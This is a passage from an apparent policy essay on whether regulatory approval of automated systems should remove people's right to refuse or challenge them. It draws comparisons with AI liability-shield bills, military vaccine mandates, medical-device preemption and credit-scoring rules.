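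Reform of the presumption itself has been slower. The Ministry of Justice didn't call for evidence on changing it until January 2025, five years after the High Court's judgment. The call focused mainly on evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and less on material that a device only records, such as text messages and photographs. The distinction is useful because requiring proof that every phone and camera worked properly would take up too much of the courts' time. The Law Commission had objected to the old rule for roughly the same reason.

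Horizon was an accounting system, and people decided whom to prosecute, so the prosecutions weren't automated decisions in California's sense. But that makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on human review, because investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries all had a chance to notice that something was wrong, and for years nearly all of them trusted the computer.

The conditional view is still defensible after this example if the quality test is kept out of the appeal. Evidence that software usually works may help decide whether an employer can use it at all. But once an applicant says it got her case wrong, the employer shouldn't be able to answer with the same evidence, because even good software makes mistakes and her case may be one of them. A law based on the conditional view should therefore give her the records of her case and make the employer defend the decision,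 as SB 947 partly does for dismissals.

### Certificates as protection from lawsuits

Some legislators have proposed giving certificates almost the opposite effect. A company whose AI had passed an outside check would gain protection when someone sued it for harm. These proposals mostly concern physical injury and property damage, so they wouldn't affect the warehouse applicant's complaint about her rejection, though they could affect her if she were hired and a robot injured her.

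The argument for such a shield is that companies need a reason to undergo checks, which are usually voluntary and cost money. A company that passes a demanding inspection may also feel it deserves better treatment in court than a rival that avoided one. Lawsuits improve safety slowly and unevenly, and a good inspector might prevent the accident.

California's SB 813 began as a strong version of this idea. It originally gave civil immunity for harm from AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025, its author had reduced the immunity to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

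Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves audits voluntary and contains no immunity or presumption. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it passed an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This seems a fair compromise, because a careful company can use its audit as evidence that it was careful, while the injured person can still argue that the audit missed something.

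Ohio's House Bill 628 would go much further. According to the official *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a court would presume a company not liable if a licensed organisation had verified its AI against the risk that caused the injury. To overcome the presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. She would have to prove that the company had done something on a fixed list, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction the verifier had ordered, and that this had caused her injury.

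Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list. Suppose a verified warehouse robot injures a worker because its developer made a negligent mistake that neither the developer nor the verifier noticed. Under the usual rules, she might well win damages from the developer. Under the Ohio bill, she would probably lose, even if everyone agreed that the robot caused her injury. If the developer had hidden something from the verifier, she would need evidence from inside the company to prove it, much as the sub-postmasters needed evidence from Fujitsu. The attorney general would have to revoke the verifier's licence if AI it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was licensed to prevent, but that wouldn't compensate her.

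The bill's supporters at a hearing included the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Fathom, an organisation that also sponsored SB 813. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) records three committee hearings, all in March 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year session ends on 31 December.

Other states have been more cautious. Connecticut will start a pilot programme in July 2027 with at most five verification organisations. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) allows a company to use its verification as evidence if a private person sues it for injury or property damage, but not if the state takes action against it. The act doesn't specify how much weight the evidence should have. A company loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

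WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists Virginia, California and Connecticut as states with such a framework. But the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only directed a commission to study whether one was feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. So none of these three states has enacted the kind of presumption Ohio is considering.

A shield would also depend on AI auditing, a profession that barely exists. Business groups including CalChamber told California legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent", with no common procedures or rules for auditors' conduct, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They were arguing against a different auditing bill, but if they are right, it is too early to let an auditor's approval defeat an injured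 person's claim.

Under the conditional view, a shield like Ohio's removes one of the justifications for withdrawing the right to refuse. The worker had no say in whether the robot was used around her, and after the accident she would find it much harder to get compensation. American law already puts some patients in a similar position, because federal approval of certain medical devices blocks many lawsuits against their makers.

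## What approval of drugs and devices takes away from patients

Medical approval normally takes nothing away from a patient. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug as good enough to offer, the maker may sell it and doctors may prescribe it, but nobody has to take it. A woman with high blood pressure can decline a pill that passed every trial, and she doesn't have to give a reason.

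California's evaluation exception merges these two decisions, because it lets an employer use a working hiring system on an applicant who has said no. Medicine also has a few exceptions in which people lose a right they would otherwise have.

The quality of a treatment is rarely enough to justify overriding a patient's refusal. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court let a state prison give antipsychotic drugs to a prisoner against his will. The drugs were already in ordinary medical use, but the prison still had to show that he was seriously ill and either dangerous or gravely disabled. A panel of people who weren't treating him also had to agree after a hearing.

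### The anthrax vaccine

American troops are the main group for whom a regulator's approval can end a right to refuse. After the 1991 Gulf War, some people suspected that experimental drugs had caused veterans' unexplained illnesses, and Congress passed a law to protect service members. Section 1107 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers investigational drugs, which the FDA allows only for research, and drugs that the military uses for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. If the FDA's research rules require consent to such a drug, only the President can waive that requirement for troops in a military operation. The FDA acknowledged that its commissioner had lost that power.

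To waive a service member's consent to a drug, the President must determine in writing that asking for it is not in the interests of national security. Until 2004, the President could also waive consent if asking was not feasible or was against the service member's own best interests, but Congress removed both grounds. A drug's benefit to a soldier is therefore no longer enough to override her refusal. Under a 1999 executive order, the Secretary of Defense must describe the threat when requesting a waiver, and the FDA must assess the evidence on the drug. The waiver lasts at most a year.

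The Pentagon started compulsory anthrax vaccination in 1998 without seeking a waiver, because it considered the vaccine fully licensed. The licence dated from 1970 and didn't specify which form of anthrax it covered. The main evidence was a 1950s trial by Philip Brachman among 1,249 textile workers who handled imported goat hair. Twenty-six of them caught anthrax, only three of whom were in the vaccine group. But 21 of the 26 had caught it through the skin, whereas the Pentagon was worried about soldiers inhaling it in an attack. The other five had inhaled it, and none of them had received the vaccine, but an expert panel advising the FDA thought five cases were too few to draw a conclusion. The FDA proposed in 1985 to classify the vaccine as safe and effective, then left the classification unfinished.

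In 1997 an assistant secretary of defense asked the FDA whether it objected to reading the anthrax vaccine's licence as covering inhaled anthrax. A senior FDA official replied by letter that this reading was "not inconsistent with the current label". Six service members and civilian workers later sued. In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (Sullivan, 2003), Judge Emmet Sullivan declined to treat the letter as the FDA's formal opinion. He noted that a vaccine can be licensed for one purpose and investigational for another. On 22 December 2003 he barred the Pentagon from giving service members the vaccine without their consent. The Pentagon had argued that asking for consent would disrupt its operations, and Sullivan answered that it was free to seek a presidential waiver.

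Eight days later, the FDA announced the classification it had left unfinished for 18 years, and declared the vaccine effective regardless of how a person was exposed. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (Sullivan, 2004), the judge called the timing "arguably highly suspicious", but he lifted his injunction for everyone except the six plaintiffs. The Pentagon ordered compulsory shots to resume the same day, according to CIDRAP News' *DoD resumes anthrax shots after judge lifts ban* (2004).

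The shots stopped again in October 2004, when Sullivan struck down the FDA's decision in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* because the public had been given no chance to comment on using the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. The 1985 proposal had concerned people such as hide and wool workers, and nobody reading it would have expected a decision about biological weapons. Sullivan didn't rule on whether the vaccine worked. This time his injunction protected everyone in the compulsory programme.

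In January 2005 the FDA gave the anthrax vaccine an emergency authorisation, which allows people to use a product before full approval. The authorisation required the Pentagon to let personnel refuse the vaccine without any penalty. About half of those offered it accepted, according to CIDRAP News' *Pentagon to resume mandatory anthrax shots for some* (2006).

The FDA meanwhile invited comments, and on 19 December 2005 it again classified the vaccine as safe and effective against every form of anthrax. In *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that this decision had ended the injunction under the injunction's own terms. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would resume compulsory vaccination, mainly for personnel in the Middle East and South Korea. Its health chief argued that low uptake had put troops at risk and made units less effective. According to the Department of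 Defense's *DoD Resumes Mandatory Anthrax Vaccinations for Select Groups*, people who had started the course but left the higher-threat areas could choose whether to continue.

Eight service members then challenged the science itself. In *Rempfer v. Sharfstein* (Garland, 2009), the appeals court accepted that five cases of inhaled anthrax were too few to analyse separately. But the FDA had explained that anthrax bacteria produce the same toxins however they enter the body, and that the vaccine helps the body neutralise those toxins. Experiments on rabbits and macaques supported this reasoning. The plaintiffs conceded that the agency's record contained no contrary scientific evidence, and the judges deferred to the FDA.

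The vaccine was the same throughout this dispute, and the evidence changed little. The human trial was about fifty years old, and an independent Institute of Medicine review had endorsed the vaccine in 2002, before the first injunction. But the FDA had now made a formal decision about this particular use after hearing objections, so a soldier who could safely refuse in 2005 could face prosecution two years later.

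The FDA reached the same conclusion before and after the comment period, so for a soldier who distrusted the vaccine, the procedure mostly delayed mandatory vaccination. But it also meant the Pentagon couldn't settle the question with a favorable letter. The FDA had to explain why it disagreed with its own expert panel, and the courts had a reasoned decision to review.

### The COVID-19 vaccine

Congress had passed a separate rule for emergency products in 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1107a. Emergency use products*, only the President can waive the requirement to tell troops that they may refuse such a product. In July 2021 the Office of Legal Counsel (2021), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the requirement was only a duty to inform people, and that emergency authorisation did not stop employers or universities from requiring COVID-19 vaccines. The office cited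 a Texas judge who had rejected a challenge to a hospital's vaccine mandate and reasoned that an employee who refused would "simply need to work somewhere else".

The Pentagon read the rule as giving troops more protection. It thought it needed a presidential waiver to compel them to take an emergency vaccine, partly because a service member who disobeys an order can face criminal punishment. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed but still advised the Pentagon to seek a waiver, since otherwise it would have to tell troops they had a choice while ordering them to take the vaccine.

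On 9 August 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told troops that he would seek the President's approval for a vaccine mandate by mid-September or as soon as the FDA licensed a vaccine (Baldor, 2021, *Pentagon to require COVID-19 vaccine for all troops by Sept. 15*). The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine on 23 August, and Austin issued the mandate the next day. The mandate covered only approved vaccines (Vergun, *Defense Secretary mandates COVID-19 vaccinations for service members*), so the Pentagon didn't need a presidential waiver of troops' right to refuse unapproved ones.

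Some troops argued that the doses available to them still came under the emergency authorisation. In *Crosby v. Austin* (2022), the court found this argument unlikely to succeed because Crosby hadn't shown that anyone would make him take an unlicensed dose. It therefore mattered whether each vial was labelled as the approved product.

FDA approval of the vaccine didn't matter in the same way to civilians. Their employers could already require the vaccine before it was approved, and approval by itself didn't oblige anyone to take it. For troops, approval removed a legal barrier and a military order made the vaccine compulsory, so neither would have been enough alone. The United States has had an all-volunteer force since 1973, so almost everyone subject to the order had agreed to obey lawful orders, though not to take this vaccine in particular. Someone who shares Simmons's view that authority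 requires consent could find more consent in that agreement than in the FDA's approval.

Congress required the Pentagon to drop the mandate while the vaccine was still approved, and Austin did so in January 2023. By then, about 98 per cent of active-duty troops in the Army and 99 per cent in the Marines, Navy and Air Force had taken the vaccine, according to The Week's *Pentagon drops COVID-19 vaccine mandate for troops* (2023). Approval had allowed the Pentagon to compel vaccination, but elected politicians could still end the mandate.

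The military forced out nearly 8,000 of those who refused, according to *DOW extends invitation to bring back troops separated for refusing COVID-19 vaccine* (Lopez, 2026). *Panel to study Pentagon's COVID vaccine mandate, troops dismissal* (Kime, 2026) puts the figure at more than 8,400. A May memo from the Department of War (2026) describes them as "unjustly discharged" and sets up a task force to help reinstate them. In July the Pentagon announced a panel to review how officials had planned and carried out the mandate.

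The Pentagon has since dropped its universal flu vaccine requirement too. Its head, Pete Hegseth, announced the change on 21 April 2026, according to NTD's *US Military Ends Influenza Vaccine Mandate* (2026). A more targeted policy replaces the requirement for active-duty troops, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon rolls back military flu vaccine requirement after 'era of betrayal'*.

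### Losing the right to sue

A patient may still refuse a medical device after it is approved, but approval can take away her right to sue the maker if she accepts the device and it injures her. Whether she can sue depends partly on how closely the FDA examined the device.

In 1987 Lora Lohr received a pacemaker made by Medtronic. It failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her lawsuit to proceed. Federal law stops states from setting device safety requirements that differ from federal ones, but the FDA had only compared Lohr's pacemaker with older models and hadn't set any such requirements for its design. The Court noted that a 510(k) review took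 about 20 hours on average, while full premarket approval took about 1,200.

Charles Riegel, by contrast, lost his case. In 1996, while widening a blocked artery, his doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. It had full premarket approval, which requires the maker to give the FDA reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled 8–1 that he could not sue over the catheter's design, labelling or manufacture under ordinary state rules. The FDA had approved that particular design, and a jury verdict against it would in effect require a different one.

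Justice Antonin Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress passed the 1976 device law to protect patients, and she doubted that it meant to take away their main way to get compensation. Patients can still sue over a fully approved device if its maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law gives them a matching claim. A patient injured by a device whose maker followed the rules usually gets nothing from the maker.

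The FDA also reviews drugs closely, but they don't fit the pattern these two cases suggest, in which a more thorough review justifies taking away more of a patient's rights. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let her keep her damages even though the FDA had approved the drug's warnings. Congress had written a clause overriding conflicting state requirements for devices, but no such clause for prescription drugs.

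Manufacturers can also be protected from lawsuits without a full review. A 2005 law protects the makers of products for public health emergencies from most lawsuits, and it covered COVID-19 vaccines while they had only emergency authorisation. The depth of review explains why Lohr could sue and Riegel couldn't, but Congress decided whether review should block lawsuits at all.

Congress can also replace the right it takes away. In 1986 it created a programme to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines. They have to apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The programme is much closer than *Riegel* to the conditional view that a person who loses a right should get a remedy in exchange.

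### Research without consent

Researchers normally need a person's consent before testing an unapproved drug on her. The statute quoted by the Office of Legal Counsel allows exceptions if asking is not feasible, if asking would be against the person's best interests, or if the study poses no more than minimal risk and has appropriate safeguards. The FDA's rules make these exceptions narrow.

Emergency research is the most serious case. Suppose a driver arrives at hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily, and researchers want to test a treatment that must start within minutes. They can include her without consent only if her life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental one might benefit her directly. There must also be no time to get permission from someone who can act for her, and no practical way to do the study while requiring consent.

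An ethics board has to approve the study, with the agreement of a doctor who isn't otherwise involved. The researchers must consult the community beforehand, publish their plans, and have an independent committee monitor the results. If they can't get permission but have time to reach a relative, they must ask whether the relative objects. They must tell the patient or her family about the study as soon as they can, and let her leave it. During a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme in the 2000s, people could refuse in advance by wearing a special bracelet.

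The minimal-risk exception covers studies that are no riskier than everyday life or a routine examination, such as some research on leftover blood samples. Congress authorised it in 2016, and the FDA's rule took effect in January 2024. An ethics board must find that the researchers couldn't practicably do the study with consent and that skipping consent won't harm people's rights or welfare. Similarly, the military may not fund research on a human subject without consent, but the Secretary of Defense can make an exception for a specific project that may directly benefit the participant and would help develop a medical product the military needs, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §980*.

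Neither of the FDA's exceptions depends on proof that the treatment works, since the research is meant to find that out. Researchers can skip consent because they can't ask or because little is at stake. Neither reason applies to the warehouse applicant, who is conscious, has already answered, and cares a good deal about getting a job. Same-day hiring is somewhat closer to an emergency, since an employer might be unable to honour every refusal in time. But on the emergency model, the employer would still have to do what it could for her, such as letting her refuse in advance.

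### AI in the clinic

Most medical devices that use AI reach the American market through the 510(k) route, so patients can usually still sue if one injures them. But a company can often get a device cleared without running a new clinical trial, because it only has to compare the device with an existing product.

In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease and was the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. It was too new for the 510(k) route, which clears devices by comparing them with ones already on the market, so the company had to show that it worked. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without it. Other companies could then get similar software cleared by comparing it with IDx-DR. Patients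 can still decline the software and see an eye doctor.

AI devices are also unusually easy to change after clearance. A company could retrain its software on new images, for example, and make it better for most patients but worse for some. Since 2022 US law has let the FDA approve a plan for such changes in advance. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they might create. It can then make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's final December 2024 guidance on AI devices recommends keeping these plans specific. A company that wants to use its software for a different disease would normally have to apply again.

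Clearance doesn't guarantee that a device will keep working. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, about 6 per cent, some more than once. Diagnostic and measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled.

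A recall may mean only that the company has to correct the software, so these figures don't show that 60 devices were useless. They may also understate the problem, because many of the 950 devices were new and had little time to fail. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a first approval as permanent. Recalls also depend on someone tracking faults after a device goes on sale, which California's hiring exception doesn't require.

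Some clinical software never goes through FDA review. Since 2016, US law has excluded certain programs that advise doctors from this review if the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. California's rules on automated decisions similarly assume that human reviewers can check a system's output. Hospitals have used some prediction tools without FDA clearance, including a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

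Patients often don't know whether any of these tools were used in their care. American doctors generally have to explain a treatment's main risks and alternatives, but it is unclear whether this duty includes telling a patient that software read her scan. A few states have begun to pass specific rules. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Texas has required doctors since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and a broader Texas disclosure law took effect in January 2026.

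Under these laws, patients are told about AI but get no right to care without it, which is the right Ploug and Holm want. A Texas patient who objects can refuse the scan or look for another doctor, but her doctor doesn't have to read the scan without AI. Illinois went further for therapy in August 2025. A therapist who records or transcribes a session must get the client's written consent before using AI to help with notes or similar tasks, so the client can refuse the software and keep her therapist. This is closer to what the warehouse applicant wants than an ordinary right to decline treatment, which in her case would only be a right not to apply.

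### What carries over to hiring and benefits

When the Pentagon first tried to justify compulsory anthrax shots, it decided for itself that the vaccine qualified for the use it had in mind. An employer relying on California's exception is in much the same position. But Judge Sullivan required a formal FDA decision before troops lost their right to refuse, while a California employer can withhold the opt-out first and wait to see whether anyone challenges its judgement.

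A similar rule for hiring would require an outside body to approve the software for a specific job. Software tested on call-centre staff wouldn't automatically qualify for choosing warehouse packers, just as evidence about skin anthrax didn't automatically cover inhaled anthrax. The employer could still argue that the same evidence applied, as the FDA did in *Rempfer*, but it would need a reason as good as the FDA's point about toxins. It would have to explain why the qualities that make someone good at answering calls also make her good at packing boxes.

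The argument from military command applies much less well to hiring. An army can plausibly say that one soldier's refusal endangers the rest of her unit, but an applicant who asks for a human recruiter endangers nobody. She also hasn't agreed to take the employer's orders. The employer can reply, as the Texas judge told the hospital staff, that she isn't being compelled and is free to work somewhere else. That reply would be stronger if California hadn't given people a right to opt out. The question is what should be enough to remove that right. In the military cases, removing the right to refuse required a public decision about the specific use.

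Benefits agencies are more like the military, because a claimant has nowhere else to go and the agency's powers come from the legislature. A legislature could let an agency refuse opt-outs once a regulator had approved its software for a particular benefit, subject to public comment and court review. But claimants, unlike troops, did not enlist, and many can't afford to give up their benefits. They would need at least the kind of protection troops have when the President waives consent, with written reasons and a permission that expires within a year.

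Some parts of the medical system would be easier to copy. An employer could file a plan for updating its software and testing each change. If an update went beyond the plan, applicants would get their opt-out back until someone had checked the new version. The employer would also have to report serious faults, so that a regulator could withdraw the software and tell the people it had wrongly rejected. The employer could then reconsider them, which is one advantage hiring has over medicine, where doctors can't undo an injection.

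## Credit scores, which people can dispute but not refuse

Medical patients have a right to refuse treatment except in special cases. American borrowers have never had a right to refuse a credit score, a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay a debt. When a woman applies for a car loan, the lender usually orders her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. A formula turns the file into a score, and the lender's software may accept or reject her application within seconds.

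Credit scoring is probably the oldest automated decision that affects large numbers of people. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company behind the FICO score in 1956 and sold their first scoring system two years later. Early systems were often paper scorecards. A clerk gave an applicant points for things like owning a home or staying in one job, added them up and compared the total with a cut-off. Computers later did the sums. In 1989 the company introduced a general score, calculated from credit bureau files, that any lender could buy.

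Credit scoring largely replaced loan officers, who were slower and not always fair. A Federal Reserve report to Congress notes that both methods use past experience to predict repayment, and neither can predict it with certainty. Some people default despite excellent scores, while others with very low scores would have repaid in full.

### Why a borrower can't insist on an unscored loan

US law mostly lets lenders choose their own methods. Lenders may decide what information they require from applicants, according to official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator (CFPB, *Comment for 1002.2*). The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets a credit bureau send a person's report to a lender once she applies for credit, without her separate permission. She can freeze her file so that new lenders can't see it, but a lender may then turn her down. She also can't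 opt out of having the credit bureaus collect and sell her financial data, as ProPublica (2026) notes.

California's new opt-out probably won't do much to change this. It covers decisions about loans, but the state's privacy law exempts much of the information that federal credit-reporting and financial-privacy laws already cover.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives job applicants more control over their reports than it gives borrowers. An employer that wants a background report on an applicant must get her written permission, and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. Her consent isn't very free, since she may lose the job if she says no, but a lender doesn't need a borrower's consent to get her report.

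Lenders have a better argument against opt-outs than most employers do. A person's payment record is important evidence about whether she will repay. If borrowers could make lenders ignore it, those with the worst records would gain the most, and lenders would soon treat any such request as a warning sign. The warehouse applicant isn't hiding anything when she asks for a recruiter, because the recruiter would read the same application.

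This argument supports using payment records more than it supports using a formula. A borrower could object only to the score and still let a loan officer read her whole file. Some lenders already assess people by hand, for instance when someone has always paid her rent but has never borrowed. However, a borrower generally can't demand a manual assessment.

### The quality test in Regulation B

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and extended it to cover age in 1976. Age was an awkward addition because it helps to predict repayment. According to BankersOnline, a trade website, Regulation B, which implements the act, was meant to prevent discrimination while still letting lenders make sound decisions. To do both, it defined good credit scoring, and that definition is the closest legal ancestor of the "works as intended" test.

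Under CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four requirements:

- Its data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied for credit within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its developers must have designed it to evaluate creditworthiness in light of the lender's legitimate business interests, which include reducing bad debts and operating costs.
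- They must have developed and validated it using accepted statistical principles and methods.
- The lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

Validation here means testing whether the scores predict repayment. If borrowers who scored 700 default as often as those who scored 600, something is wrong with the system. The regulation doesn't set a timetable for revalidation, but the CFPB commentary suggests methods. A lender could calculate the share of late payers in each band of scores, or check whether its recent applicants resemble the people it used to validate the system.

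A lender may buy a system from someone else, but must validate it on its own borrowers once the lender has enough experience with them. If the system fails that validation, it no longer qualifies for that lender, however well it works elsewhere. A comparable rule for hiring would stop the warehouse from relying indefinitely on the seller's results from call centres.

Regulation B therefore specifies what the system must predict, what sort of evidence counts, and that the system must be revalidated periodically, all of which California's exception leaves open. But it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require lenders to compare the system with loan officers or to count the good borrowers they reject, who are as hard to identify as the able applicants an employer turns away. The lender is responsible for its own validation, so no outsider has to confirm the result.

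Mortgages are a partial exception. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, must validate and approve any credit score they require, under the federal rule reprinted in O'Reilly's *Final rule on credit scores from FHFA*. They don't sell the scores, so they are more independent than a lender checking its own system, though they have money at stake too.

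### What a lender gains by passing

A lender whose system meets the four requirements may use an applicant's age to help predict whether she will repay. But CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires the lender to treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as the most favoured younger group. If a scorecard gives 10 points to people under 30 and 40 points to people aged 45 to 61, it must give at least 40 points to everyone aged 62 or over, even if the lender's data would support fewer.

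Regulation B calls every other way of assessing applicants a judgmental system. A lender using one may not treat age as a predictor, but may consider it when assessing something else about the applicant. For example, a loan officer can't reject a man because he is 60, but can ask whether his retirement income will cover the payments on a long loan.

So passing the quality test takes a protection away from some people. A lender that has validated its system can take points off a 24-year-old's score for her age, whereas a loan officer couldn't mark her down for her age alone. This is the best support that Regulation B offers for California's exception, since in both cases evidence about a system's general performance lets a business do something to an individual that the law would otherwise forbid.

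But the permission is much narrower than California's. It covers only one fact about the applicant, age, and Congress wrote it into the statute. It also doesn't remove an opt-out, because the 24-year-old never had a right to an unscored decision. If the lender's system failed the test, the lender would still score her, but without using her age.

The test also doesn't cover most of the scores people know. Bureau scores leave out age, so the definition doesn't apply to them, according to BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores*. Lenders have commercial reasons to check that these scores work, but their right to use them never depended on the scores passing Regulation B's test.

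Lenders also can't use information just because it makes their predictions more accurate. Federal Reserve (2010) testimony lists race, colour, religion, national origin and sex as things no scoring system may consider, with no exception for validated systems. Lenders may not use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children. They must also judge the reliability of part-time wages or alimony from the applicant's actual circumstances, not from group statistics. In these cases, the law protects people from being judged by a generalisation even if it is true.

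### What borrowers got instead

Borrowers have rights that help them find and challenge mistakes. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell her so and explain that she can get a free copy from the bureau and dispute any errors in it, according to testimony held by the Senate Commerce Committee. The lender must also give her its main reasons, such as too many missed payments, or tell her that she can ask for them. Since 2011, it has generally also had to disclose the score it used.

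If a borrower disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It usually asks the company that supplied the entry to check it, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. She can sue a bureau that breaks these rules. But she can dispute only the data, so if her file is accurate she has nothing to dispute, even if the score badly underestimates how likely she is to repay.

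Regulation B partly fills that gap. If a lender considers credit history, it must also consider, on request, any information the applicant offers to show that the history misrepresents her. For example, she could explain that she missed three payments while in hospital. The lender may still refuse her, but it can't ignore what she sent on the grounds that its scores are generally reliable. California's evaluation exception has no equivalent requirement.

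### How often the files are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in credit reports dates from December 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on 1,001 people chosen to resemble the general public. A member of the study team helped each person look for possible errors in their reports and dispute them. FICO then recalculated the scores so the researchers could see how much each correction changed them.

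About one person in five had at least one error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, but only slightly more than one in ten saw a score change. About one in twenty saw a change of more than 25 points, enough that the error could have made a loan more expensive. One in 250 saw a change of more than 100 points.

*FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, by the bureaus' trade association, CDIA, cites a 2011 study in which errors had lowered fewer than 1 per cent of scores. It also treats as good news a finding that only 1.3 to 3.9 per cent of consumers file disputes. But if one person in five has an error that a bureau would correct, as the FTC's results suggest, most people with errors apparently never ask for a correction.

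More recent evidence is less rigorous. In 2024 more than 4,000 volunteers took part in Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup*, and 44 per cent of those who managed to check their reports found at least one mistake. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody confirmed the mistakes, so this figure doesn't show that reports have become worse since 2012. Some of the mistakes were in personal details and may not have affected a score.

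The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2019 it received about 352,400 complaints about all financial products combined. But one person can complain about several companies, and firms that charge people to clean up their credit records have filed large numbers of complaints, so the number of real errors may have grown much less than the number of complaints. Companies reported providing some form of relief, such as correcting a report, for 40 per cent of the 2025 credit reporting complaints they received.

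### A sound formula and someone else's debt

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score because her reports included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She wanted to move with her disabled father to a more accessible home, but didn't think she could qualify to buy one. According to ProPublica, she disputed the debt twice with the three main credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt was hers. She tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager that said she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it didn't believe the request came from her. She sued the bureaus in January 2026.

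The scoring formula may have worked perfectly. People who owe an extra $240,000 are probably riskier borrowers, and a formula that ignored such a debt would be worse. But the debt was attributed to the wrong person, and testing the formula would not correct that error.

Validation can easily miss mistakes like this. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have the same low score, and 50 of them have it only because of other people's debts. Of the 950 with accurate files, 190 (20 per cent) default, but only two of the other 50 (4 per cent) do. The lender predicted that 20 per cent of the whole group would default, and 19.2 per cent did. It will reasonably conclude that its system works, although 48 reliable borrowers may have paid too much for their loans because of the errors in their files.

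A proper investigation by the bureau would help these people far more than a more accurate formula. The law requires a "reasonable investigation" of a dispute. NCLC (2026), an issue brief from the National Consumer Law Center, a borrowers' advocacy group, argues that the bureaus have automated the process so heavily that it no longer qualifies. It also criticises courts for excusing bureaus that can describe a dispute as "legal". That could matter to someone like Sheppard, since whether a person owes a debt is partly a legal question.

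In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers answering disputes about 38 million entries. If they had handled every entry themselves, each would have handled nearly 900 per working day. The company says it has hired more people since, but hasn't said how many.

People who complain to the regulator after an earlier dispute don't always get much closer attention. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the bureaus had sent some near-identical replies more than 1,000 times each. By mid-2025 all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to respond. Identical replies may suit identical complaints, which credit-repair firms often send, but they are little help to someone with an unusual problem.

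### When Europe treats the score as the decision

In European law, by contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions whether or not they are accurate. For years it was unclear whether the article covered credit bureaus. SCHUFA, Germany's main bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score for them. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, borrowers would have a gap in their legal protection, because the bureau could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't explain a score whose workings it didn't know.

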